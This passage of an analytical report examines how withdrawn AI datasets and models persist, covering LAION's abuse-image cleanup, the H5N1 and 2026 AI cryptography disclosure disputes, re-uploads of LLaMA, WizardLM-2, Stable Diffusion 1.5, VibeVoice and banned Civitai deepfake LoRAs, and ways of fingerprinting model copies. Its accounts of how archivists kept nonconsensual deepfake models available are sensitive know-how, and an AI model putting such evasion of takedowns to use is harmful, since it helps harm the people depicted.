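Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected images in Thiel's report of December 2023. LAION took down the dataset and an earlier one, LAION-400M. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION said in *Releasing Re-LAION 5B* (2024) that it had removed 2,236 links after comparing its list with material from child-protection organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain.

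LAION removed fewer links than the number of images Thiel suspected of showing abuse, but the two figures count different things. Thiel included images that software had classified as likely abuse, while LAION looked for matches with links and images that the organisations had already catalogued. An abuse image that nobody had catalogued could therefore remain in the cleaned version.

LAION could not delete the old lists that other people held, so it urged them to switch to the new version and suggested that they use it to clean datasets they had made from the old one. An old list also becomes less harmful when websites remove the images, because its links stop working, but this does not affect copies that people downloaded earlier. Possessing such images is a crime in many countries, which gives holders a stronger reason to delete them than users of MS-Celeb-1M had. There is no public count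 of how many have done so.

Models that developers had already trained on the old list, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, also stayed as they were.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Researchers can take back little of what they publish, so the decision to publish matters more than any later withdrawal. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to make that decision. Published research can both help people misuse a technology and help others prevent the misuse, and Shevlane and Dafoe ask which effect is likely to be larger.

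They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, perhaps by discovering it themselves, and whether attackers could understand and use it. They also ask how many defenders would work on a solution, whether a good one is possible, and how hard it would be to put into use everywhere.

Publishing a fault in a web browser, after giving the company some time to fix it, will often help defenders more than criminals. Criminals may find the fault on their own, so silence offers limited protection, and the company can send most users a fix within days. A method for imitating anybody's voice from a few seconds of speech is harder to defend against, because no software update can fix people's willingness to trust a familiar voice. Banks and families would have to change their habits, which might take years.

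Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where openness often favours defence, without establishing that it does so in AI. Using their framework to decide whether to publish requires estimating how soon others would make the same discovery, but a person keeping a discovery secret cannot see how close others are to making it.

Two known examples of withheld discoveries come from cryptography, the study of codes and encryption. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, and three academics in the United States found it independently in 1977. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis and agreed not to publish it. Two Israeli cryptographers published their own discovery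 of it in 1990. The first discovery stayed secret for about four years and the second for about sixteen. These cases may not be typical, because we never hear about secrets that nobody has rediscovered or revealed.

### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011, two groups of scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The scientists wanted to know whether it could change in a way that would cause a pandemic.

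They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see those details would receive them separately.

Nobody found a workable way to do this. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in every affected country, and then trust hundreds of recipients to keep the details private. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference by then. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

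The board reviewed revised versions in March. Fouchier had made clearer that his ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air, and supporters of publication argued that knowing the mutations would help people watch for them in wild viruses. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper abroad, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

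The attempt to restrict the papers therefore delayed their publication by about six months, but it affected the research for longer. Flu scientists suspended experiments of this kind for about a year from January 2012. In 2014, the US government paused funding for some of them. When it ended the pause in 2017, it began requiring a special review before funding new ones. A review before funding can prevent a dangerous result from being produced, whereas the 2011 panel reviewed finished papers that several people had already read.

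### Anthropic's encryption result

In late 2026, governments and AI companies faced similar decisions about encryption. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can quickly factor a very large number into the two primes that produce it. A powerful enough quantum computer could do this. Nobody is known to have built one, but governments have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by quantum ones. Two of the US standards for it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

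On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models had produced. One describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that beats every known method, but only for keys far larger than any in use. For real keys it is much slower than existing attacks, which are far too slow to be a practical threat, as Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

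The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, saw the results before publication. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the panel estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers. It expected researchers to improve the quantum attack, but left open whether they could ever make it practical.

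Publishing this result was easy to justify by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, because attackers could not use it and cryptographers needed to examine it. Martin reports that no independent mathematician had yet checked the proofs. Anthropic supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, but only AI models had compared the Lean statements with the claims in the papers.

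Most of the complaints were about the wait. Anthropic had sent drafts to cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, and rumours spread during the two weeks before publication. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces some of them. On 24 November, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours of an AI company with a fast way to factor numbers, which would break RSA. He did not know how much to believe them and later struck the comment through. On 28 November, an app developer repeated a similar rumour, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard it too.

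The papers did not concern RSA. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Withholding harmless results can therefore cause alarm if people know something is coming but not what it is.

### The warnings of 2 December

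Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency responsible for codes, said AI companies had privately told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It called these discoveries and the prospect of quantum computers a significant threat, and told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

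The NSA also issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies said the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

That night, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Cloudflare jointly urged everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been "briefed on something" he could not yet fully describe. When asked what was vulnerable, he said to assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption. Reuters could not reconcile the agencies' reassurance with the other warnings, according to The Korea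 Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*.

The official statements can both be true, because a discovery might threaten military secrets that have to stay safe for decades but not put anyone's bank account at risk this year. This is only a possible reading, since the agencies have not explained the difference.

It is also unclear whether the NSA meant Anthropic's lattice papers. The agency referred to several companies, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged, as Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds*. The guidance told operators to remove some widely used methods, but none of these was approved for national security systems, and the NSA did not claim that anyone had broken them. It suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. This would be odd advice if the agency knew of a practical way to break RSA at every key size, though it might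 also have avoided changing its advice in a way that revealed such knowledge.

Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, gave three possible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Somebody may have found a way for ordinary computers to break a system now in use, which he said would be fairly serious if it was efficient. Or they may have found a quantum attack that needs a smaller machine, or a better way to correct a quantum computer's errors. He said that no public information favoured any of the three. The title of Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) goes well beyond what the NSA said.

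On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The New York Times and the Financial Times then reported that the NSA, before issuing its public warning, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to the Times, the NSA wanted any further work to be done by a small, separate team that coordinated closely with it. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the request did not concern Anthropic's lattice papers, and adds that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. If the reports are right, officials were worried about something that is still unpublished.

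### Whether secrecy can last long enough

If the undisclosed discovery is a practical attack on RSA, organisations can already defend against it by switching to post-quantum methods. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, according to Martin. The rest will take longer, since some organisations will have to replace hardware. A US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to change their key exchange by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish, according to Matishak and Martin.

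The discovery might not stay secret until the 2030 deadline. If an AI model made it, another model of similar ability might make it too, and the best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. This comparison is rough because the companies used unreleased models, and a discovery may depend on luck, expert guidance or a great deal of computing. But even a two-year head start would end before the deadline.

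A withheld discovery could get out sooner if someone stole it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the Rand Corporation, a research organisation. Reuters could not verify the report. A description of an attack would be much easier to steal than a model's weights, because it might fit in a few pages.

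New defences cannot prevent all the damage a published attack could do. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Switching to better encryption protects future messages, but not copies already intercepted. Keeping an attack on the old encryption secret would protect those copies for as long as the secret lasted, which is a good argument for withholding the attack even after most systems have switched.

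There is a reasonable case for urging people to change their encryption while keeping the method private, but the warning itself reveals information.

### How an announcement helps others find a result

Most research projects fail, and people avoid problems they expect to be impossible. Learning that somebody has solved a problem removes much of the risk of working on it. For example, OpenAI revealed little more than the idea behind o1, and DeepSeek matched the model about four months later.

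Suppose a group thinks there is a probability p that it can find a fast attack on RSA. Success would be worth V dollars to the group and the search would cost C dollars. If money is all that matters to it, the search is worthwhile when

p × V > C

Let V be $20 million, C be $1 million and p be 2%. The expected gain is $400,000, so the group does not bother. Then an official hints that somebody has found an attack. How much the group should change its mind depends on how much likelier the hint would be if the attack existed than if it did not. Call this ratio k. By Bayes' rule, the group multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by k:

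| Kind of hint | k | New value of p | Expected gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 | 3.9% | $0.8 million |
| Fairly clear | 10 | 17% | $3.4 million |

The search is not worth trying with the vague hint but well worth it with the clearer one. The numbers are invented and rest on the simplifying assumption that the group could find any attack that exists.

The NSA's advice to adopt post-quantum methods was a weak hint on its own, because the agency would have given it anyway to guard against quantum computers. Its mention of private discoveries was a stronger hint. Prince revealed more when he confirmed that he had learned of something and named the kinds of encryption to worry about. He may only have been recommending caution, but anyone deciding where to look now has two kinds of encryption to start with. A hint can also lower C, because a group that knows which systems are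 vulnerable wastes less time on others.

Officials could reduce the risk by keeping quiet about discoveries and relying on the older quantum argument. But many organisations have been slow to act even though officials have made that argument for years, and an unexplained rush would probably start rumours anyway.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the company's researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to a report by The Information cited in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. Avoiding the discovery would leave OpenAI with no such secret to leak or announce, but also unable to warn anyone about a weakness that a less cautious group went on to find.

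## What happened to copies of withdrawn models

Copies of the best-known withdrawn models appeared within days, and sometimes within hours. It is much harder to tell whether fewer people used the models afterwards. One mirror of a deleted image generator has millions of downloads and another has three downloads, so checking whether the files still exist is not enough to measure use.

The table compares four models whose developers tried to stop or reverse their spread. Meta had never published LLaMA's weights, so the copies came from a leak.

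| | LLaMA (Meta) | WizardLM-2 (Microsoft) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Runway) | VibeVoice 7B (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Produces** | Text | Text | Images | Speech |
| **Time online** | Approved researchers only; leaked after a week | A few hours in April 2024 | Almost two years, until August 2024 | About nine days, until September 2025 |
| **Reason given for removal** | Unauthorised distribution | Missed toxicity test | Old and unmaintained | Uses contrary to its stated purpose |
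| **Licence** | Non-commercial | Apache 2.0 | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | MIT |
| **First known re-upload** | Within a day of the leak | Within hours | Within nine days | Within about a day |
| **Developer's next step** | Asked hosts to remove copies | Promised to release it again | No known action against copies | Released a more restricted speech model |
| **Latest evidence of copies** | March 2023 | April 2024 | July 2026 | August 2026 |

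The dates in the last row show only where the record ends, so copies with an early date may still exist. Outsiders copied all four models, including Meta's, the only one whose developer had not allowed outsiders to pass it on.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. On 3 March someone shared them as a torrent and posted the link on the forum 4chan. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of the file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. By the next day, copies were also on Hugging Face.

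On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies, and it did. Later that month, GitHub took down a program that downloaded the weights from a mirror, a day after Meta sent a copyright notice. Both hosts cooperated, so this was a fair test of how well takedown requests work against a popular model. The requests made the weights harder to find on two large sites, but the torrent did not depend on either site.

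There is no public count of how many people used the leaked weights before and after the takedowns. In July 2023, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, with weights that outsiders could download and use for many commercial purposes, which left little reason to look for the leaked model. Use of the original LLaMA probably fell after that regardless of the takedowns, so a decline would be weak evidence that they worked. The same problem arises with any old model, because users move to better ones.

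### WizardLM-2

Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Asia released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot. The researchers had skipped this step, in which the board tests whether a model can do harmful things such as create violent or disturbing material.

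404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people downloaded the model in the few hours it was available and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The article concluded that nobody could now effectively remove the model from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment.

The researchers had announced three versions of WizardLM-2 but uploaded only two, with the 70-billion-weight version due "in the coming days". By the time they withdrew the model, people outside the team already had copies of the two uploaded versions, so the withdrawal fully contained only the third.

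The WizardLM team apologised on Hugging Face, said it was unfamiliar with the company's new release process, and promised to publish the model again once it had finished the test. The team's posts on its page over the next ten months included a new research paper but not the model. During that time, anyone who wanted WizardLM-2 had to use a copy from someone outside the team.

OctoAI, a company that helped customers deploy models, worked with the testing firm Vijil to check a copy of the largest published version for toxic output, an issue directly related to the reason for the withdrawal. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* compares the model with the one it was built from and with a popular rival. OctoAI had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, so its test is no substitute for a review by the safety board. But if every host had removed its copies, outsiders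 could not have run this test, and the public would have had to wait for Microsoft's test.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the best of these cases for studying use, because many people and programs already relied on it when Runway deleted it. About a month before the deletion, Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page on Hugging Face had 11,100 likes.

Stability AI, another company behind Stable Diffusion, had earlier asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly. Stability AI then withdrew its request, according to the Hugging Face discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*, and the page stayed up.

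Runway deleted the page on 29 August 2024. Thiel had been calling for the withdrawal of such models, but Runway did not mention abuse images. According to ABC News, it told reporters that the deletion was a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody had been actively maintaining. That explanation gives people with copies no reason to delete them.

By 7 September a community account on the same hub was offering a mirror. Its address was almost the same as the old one, so a programmer could repair broken software by changing the account name in one line. In November 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* listing showed 2.36 million beside the main model and 476,000 beside a related model that fills in missing parts of pictures. The figures are unlabelled, but the hub normally shows the past month's downloads there.

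Other copies had far fewer downloads. An upload by ckpt, in *sd15*, had 9,410 downloads in a month, and an archival copy by ZXC172, in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, had three. The counts come from different dates, but that can't explain such a large gap. Almost everyone who downloads the model from Hugging Face seems to use the same mirror.

People find the mirror easily. On the hub's forum, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, reported being unable to open Runway's page and asked for a licence to be reset, apparently unaware that the page was gone. Someone replied that Runway's repository no longer existed and gave the address of the mirror.

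Automated fetching probably inflates the mirror's count of 2.36 million downloads, so the count is not a number of people. There is no comparable count from before the deletion, so the figure cannot show whether use rose or fell. Likes cannot show this either. The mirror had 886, about a twelfth of the original's total, but the original had collected its likes over almost two years, and they did not transfer when users moved to the mirror.

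Even so, Runway's deletion was a poor test of the argument from effort, which holds that casual misusers will give up if finding another copy is troublesome. Hugging Face had hosted the original, and a few days later it hosted an equally convenient copy. It could have deleted the main mirror too, which would have interrupted nearly all of the downloads at once. Download counts for the smaller copies would then have shown how many people looked for a replacement.

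### VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. It turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers, and it can imitate a voice from a recording. The larger version's seven billion weights followed a day later. By 4 September Microsoft had taken everything down, and volunteers had already put up a backup.

On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) explained that it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its purpose, and had disabled the project's GitHub page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could never meet that condition for the copies, because it had no means of supervising them. In the current version of the notice (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025), the company drops the condition and says only that it has removed the text-to-speech code.

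The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft removed the code and the larger model, but its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still offered the smaller speech model in July 2026, with a count of 35,100 beside it. Volunteers had saved the code, so anyone who had only the weights could get it from them.

Outsiders then made the withdrawn model easier to use than Microsoft had:

- AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* mirror puts Microsoft's weights and the volunteers' code in one place, so that the studio's own program can download them automatically. People who use the program need not search for the model, or even know that Microsoft withdrew part of it.
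- A user called cstr, in *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, compressed the larger model so that it needs less memory. This version had 1,890 downloads in a month in the spring of 2026.
- Bezzam, in *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, adapted the larger model to work with Transformers, a widely used software library. It was still available in August 2026.

The volunteer who maintains the backups account on Hugging Face also kept a copy of the larger model under a separate account named after VibeVoice. If Hugging Face had closed the backups account, that copy would have remained.

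A newer model may also draw people away from a withdrawn one. Microsoft released its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, in December 2025 with a fixed set of voices that users cannot easily replace, and anyone who wants a different voice has to contact the company. By July 2026 the hub showed a count of 649,000 for it, more than 18 times the count for the older speech model that Microsoft still offered.

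The newer model is also smaller and faster, which may be the main reason for its popularity. Its success still suggests that many people who want synthetic speech do not need to imitate a particular person. Those who do gain nothing from the replacement and will still look for a copy of the old model. Replacing a model may therefore be more effective at getting legitimate users to switch than at stopping misuse.

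### The Civitai archive

In the cases above, developers withdrew their own work. In May 2025, a hub banned a whole category of other people's models, and its users organised to save them.

Early in May Civitai indicated that pressure from payment processors would force it to change its content policy, and some users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord. Later that month 404 Media reported the ban on models of real people. Civitai promised uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed these models, and the archivists used that time to download as much as they could.

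Civitai's advance notice was fair to uploaders who had no other copy of their work, but it also alerted everyone else that the whole category was about to disappear. Runway and Microsoft seem to have given no warning, and people copied their models anyway. Still, fewer of Civitai's models might have survived an abrupt removal, because there were tens of thousands of them and many probably had so few users that nobody may have kept a copy.

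Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich who had been collecting data from Civitai, found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. They gave a list of these models to a reporter at 404 Media, who looked them up on the archivists' search site and found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face that July. The Discord group still had hundreds of members, who were finding more of the deleted models and uploading them. Some shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, that transferred Civitai models there in batches.

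Transformer explains that many of these files are small add-ons called LoRAs rather than complete models. They make a general image generator produce images of a particular person. Most of those Transformer examined were made for two generators designed for pornography. LoRAs are much smaller than the generators they modify, so volunteers can copy thousands of them without much storage or time.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week after that article, Transformer found the models still online. The company's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report anything they found. She did not say whether the company was looking for the models itself.

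Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed only some of them. It had not banned the most active uploaders, and a brief further search found that the same accounts had uploaded many more models clearly intended for deepfake pornography. It is not known whether Hugging Face took further action after that.

Just a few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the collection, so Hugging Face could have removed a large part of it by closing them, without identifying each model. The archivists might have opened new accounts, but they would have had to upload everything again and update every link on their search site. The models survived on Hugging Face partly because volunteers were determined and partly because the company did little to remove them.

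### Withdrawn models that leave no story

Famous cases give a misleading idea of how often copies survive, because journalists have a story only when a deleted model turns up all over the internet. Users who cannot find an old model usually choose another one without telling anybody.

If developers withdrew 1,000 models in a year, public copies of 50 survived, and reporters wrote only about those 50, every published case would involve a surviving copy, even though 95% of the models had no public copies left. These numbers are invented, but the famous cases don't rule them out.

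The Civitai figures are the best available correction because Wagner and Cetinic started with a list of models that a host had deleted. Two months later, copies of about one in ten had been found on Hugging Face. The share that survived must be higher, perhaps much higher, because 404 Media looked only at Hugging Face, could not see copies on private disks, and does not say how much of the list its reporter checked.

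It is hard to confirm that every copy of a withdrawn model is gone, because nobody can search every private disk. A researcher could show at most that an ordinary person can no longer find it. There is no documented case of every copy of a widely downloaded model being lost. The 936 compressed models that disappeared from Hugging Face along with their uploader's account may be gone, but other people may have saved some of those files or made equivalent ones. Tens of thousands of models deleted from Civitai had not been located on Hugging Face, but they may be elsewhere.

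A fair estimate would need a list of models compiled before anyone knew which would be withdrawn. Researchers could record every model on a hub on a given day, wait a year, and then look for copies of those that had disappeared.

The bias may matter less for the models that cause the most concern. People save models they value, so the ones that vanish are probably those that few people wanted to use or misuse. If a hub is worried about a popular model, the famous cases are a better guide to what will happen to it than an average over thousands of neglected models would be.

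### Looking for an effect on use

None of these cases includes a count of the model's total use before and after its removal, and no published study appears to measure this for any model. Such a study would be difficult because hubs show a model's download count on its page, so deleting the page also removes the public record of earlier use. Unless someone saved that count, a researcher who starts after the withdrawal can't compare use of the mirrors with use of the original. Download counts also exclude torrents, private transfers and continued use of copies downloaded before the removal.

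The closest good evidence is about films and television. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examined three rounds of court-ordered blocking of piracy sites by Britain's largest internet providers, which served about 98% of the market. The providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site, in May 2012, another 19 sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The blocks left all the pirated files online but made them harder to reach, much like when a few hubs remove a model that remains available elsewhere.

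### How the British study worked

Danaher and colleagues bought data from a company that pays people to let it record their web browsing. For 2014, they had monthly figures for 24,620 people over seven months. For the two earlier blocks, the company would release only averages for ten groups of at least 200 users each, so the evidence for those years is less detailed.

Everyone was subject to the blocks, so there was no untouched group to compare with. Danaher and colleagues relied instead on the fact that a block hardly affects a person who never used the blocked sites and greatly affects a person who used them every day. In simplified form, their method fits this equation:

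ln(visits after / visits before) = a + b × T

The visits are to some other kind of site, such as paid streaming services, and T is the number of times the person visited the blocked sites each month before the block. a measures changes that affected everybody, such as the growing popularity of Netflix. b measures the effect of the block, if light and heavy users would otherwise have followed similar trends. For paid streaming in 2014, b was 0.0104, so for each extra monthly visit a person had made to the blocked sites, their visits to paid services rose by about 1% more than they otherwise would have.

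| Sites blocked | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Down 80–95% | Up at other torrent sites | No lasting increase |
| 19 (2013) | Down 80–90% | Down at file-storage sites, but no fall found at torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Down 88% | Down | Up 7–12% |

The increases in the last column are for people who had used the blocked sites, and are measured against an estimate of what they would have done without the block.

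Blocking The Pirate Bay alone mostly sent people elsewhere. Its heaviest users went from 231 visits a month to 12, but their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. Some users also turned to virtual private networks, which get around a national block by hiding the user's country. In 2014, when multiple sites were blocked, the 122 heaviest users of those sites cut their visits to other piracy sites from 179 a month to 62.

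The single block may still have reduced piracy. The 22 or so extra visits to other torrent sites replaced only a tenth of the visits that the heaviest users had stopped making to The Pirate Bay. But visits are a poor measure of piracy, because one visit can lead to many downloads. People selected for unusually heavy use in the spring would also probably have used the site less by the summer even without the block. The evidence is firmer that the single block produced no lasting move to paid services, while the larger blocks did.

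### Why blocking several sites worked better

Danaher and colleagues considered two explanations. People might have feared being caught after seeing the authorities act against so many sites. Or they might have thought it was too much trouble to find a new site, learn to use it and decide whether it was safe.

The results for 2013 favour the second explanation. Several of the blocked sites collected links to films on file-storage sites. After the block, visits to the storage sites fell, although those sites were still open. Visits to torrent sites, which did not depend on the links, did not fall, although fear of punishment should have reduced visits to both kinds of site.

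This supports part of the case for removing copies of AI models. People sometimes give up when searching becomes more trouble, even though the files are still there, but closing one source may achieve little if they already know another. The archivists' search site for Civitai's models closely resembles the link sites. Without it, most people would have no practical way to find the model of a particular woman among files named "Test model", so action against the search site might reduce use more than deleting a few hundred files.

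Danaher and colleagues also compared earlier studies by whether the authorities had removed the pirated files or only closed a route to them. The closure of Megaupload, a storage site that held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, increased digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5–8.5%. The closure of Kino.to, a German link site, did not increase legal viewing, and new link sites soon replaced it.

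A 2016 study by the economist Imke Reimers examined a case closer to the removal of model copies, in which publishers hired a company to find pirated e-books, have websites take them down and have search engines drop the links. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15%, although the company did not remove every copy. It kept pursuing individual files on many sites, which no developer in the cases above is known to have tried for long.

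The studies have limits even as evidence about films. Danaher and colleagues followed people for only three months after each block, so the effect may have faded later as users found new sites they trusted. Their research centre also receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which has an interest in showing that blocking works. The researchers say that no outside party had any control over their work.

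### Where the comparison with models fails

People usually download a model only once, so removing it can discourage only those who arrive later or lose their copy. Blocking a piracy website hinders its users repeatedly because they return for each new film. Removal is most like a website block when a program downloads the model each time it starts, as some programs built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. Even then, the program's maintainer can switch it to a mirror so that its users don't have to search for another copy.

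The alternatives are different too. A person who gives up on pirated films can pay a few pounds a month for a legal service that offers much the same thing. The quality of that alternative must have contributed to the effect in Britain, where Netflix had started only in January 2012. A fraudster who cannot find one chat model can download another, but nobody offers a lawful substitute for a model that makes sexual pictures of a woman without her consent. Some people looking for one would stop, while others might be more persistent than film viewers because they have no alternative.

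For the same reason, the 7–12% figure cannot be applied to models. It measures the increase in use of paid streaming services, not how many people stopped pirating, let alone how many would stop misusing AI.

The blocks were also far more thorough than anything hosts have done with a withdrawn model. A court order covered nearly every British internet user, and in 2014 it blocked dozens of sites in the same month. Runway deleted one page on one hub, and the hub did not remove the mirrors. Civitai removed its models of real people while Hugging Face accepted thousands of them. Meta came closest to coordinated removal, with prompt help from two large hosts, but the torrent was already circulating and nobody counted the users. The British results suggest that removal by one host at a time, almost the only approach anyone has tried with AI models, is the least likely to work.

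## Identifying a copy and checking that it is genuine

Identifying a copy of a model and checking that it is genuine both require comparing a file with a known original. Hugging Face could have removed many of the models banned from Civitai by closing a few accounts. To remove the rest, it would have to recognise individual files, and names such as "LORA" and "Test model" don't identify the person a model depicts. People who want to use a withdrawn model need to know whether anyone has altered the weights. The popular mirror of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, belongs to a community account, not to Runway.

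### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Files with the same contents have the same hash, regardless of their names or locations.

Suppose a model has only four weights. We could calculate a simple code for it by multiplying the first weight by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

| File | Weights | Total | Code |
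|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 7, 31, 4 | 135 | 35 |
| Copy with a new name | 12, 7, 31, 4 | 135 | 35 |
| One weight changed | 12, 7, 32, 4 | 138 | 38 |
| Compressed by rounding to the nearest ten | 10, 10, 30, 0 | 120 | 20 |

This code is too weak for real use, because it has only 100 possible values and many other sets of weights also give 35. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A hash can therefore show that two files are identical, but not that they are similar.

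Civitai identified its models by their SHA-256 hashes, and researchers gave 404 Media a list of deleted models that included these hashes. The archivists' search site also accepts a hash, and returns sample images and links to the copies on Hugging Face. The hashes could help a host find and remove those copies, or help someone else find a model to run.

A host cannot use the hash of an original model to find the model's derivatives. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models, and none of them would match the hash of the model it came from. A host can record the hash of each compressed copy it removes to block re-uploads of the same file, but somebody has to find each new version first.

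### Comparing weights

To find derivatives, a host needs a test that still works after someone changes the model, which researchers call fingerprinting or provenance testing. Measuring the distance between two sets of weights is not enough. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives the example of CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on computer code. The weights of two independently trained models are closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's are.

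*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma et al., 2025) looks for features of the weights that survive further training. A language model's weights form large grids of numbers, each with a list of singular values that measure how strongly the grid amplifies different patterns in its input. Further training mainly affects the small singular values, so the paper compares the large ones. The table shows some of its results for Llama 2 7B, along with those of PCS, an older method that compares the weights more directly. A score near 1 suggests a common origin.

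| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Wang and colleagues' method | PCS |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, trained further on conversations | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Llemma, trained further on mathematics | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Sheared-Llama 1.3B, cut down to a much smaller model | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| OPT 6.7B, unrelated | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unrelated | 0.00 | 0.00 |

PCS would miss Sheared-Llama completely. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also found that PCS detected almost no similarity after a model was pruned (had some of its weights removed). The newer method clearly separates the models in the table, but Wang and colleagues tested only 55 pairs, built around two original models.

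*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested several methods on more than 110 pairs of models. The existing methods recognised models with a common base, but often could not distinguish unrelated models from different-sized models in the same series. This is not a serious problem for a host removing copies, because a smaller model that the developer trained separately is not a copy of the withdrawn one.

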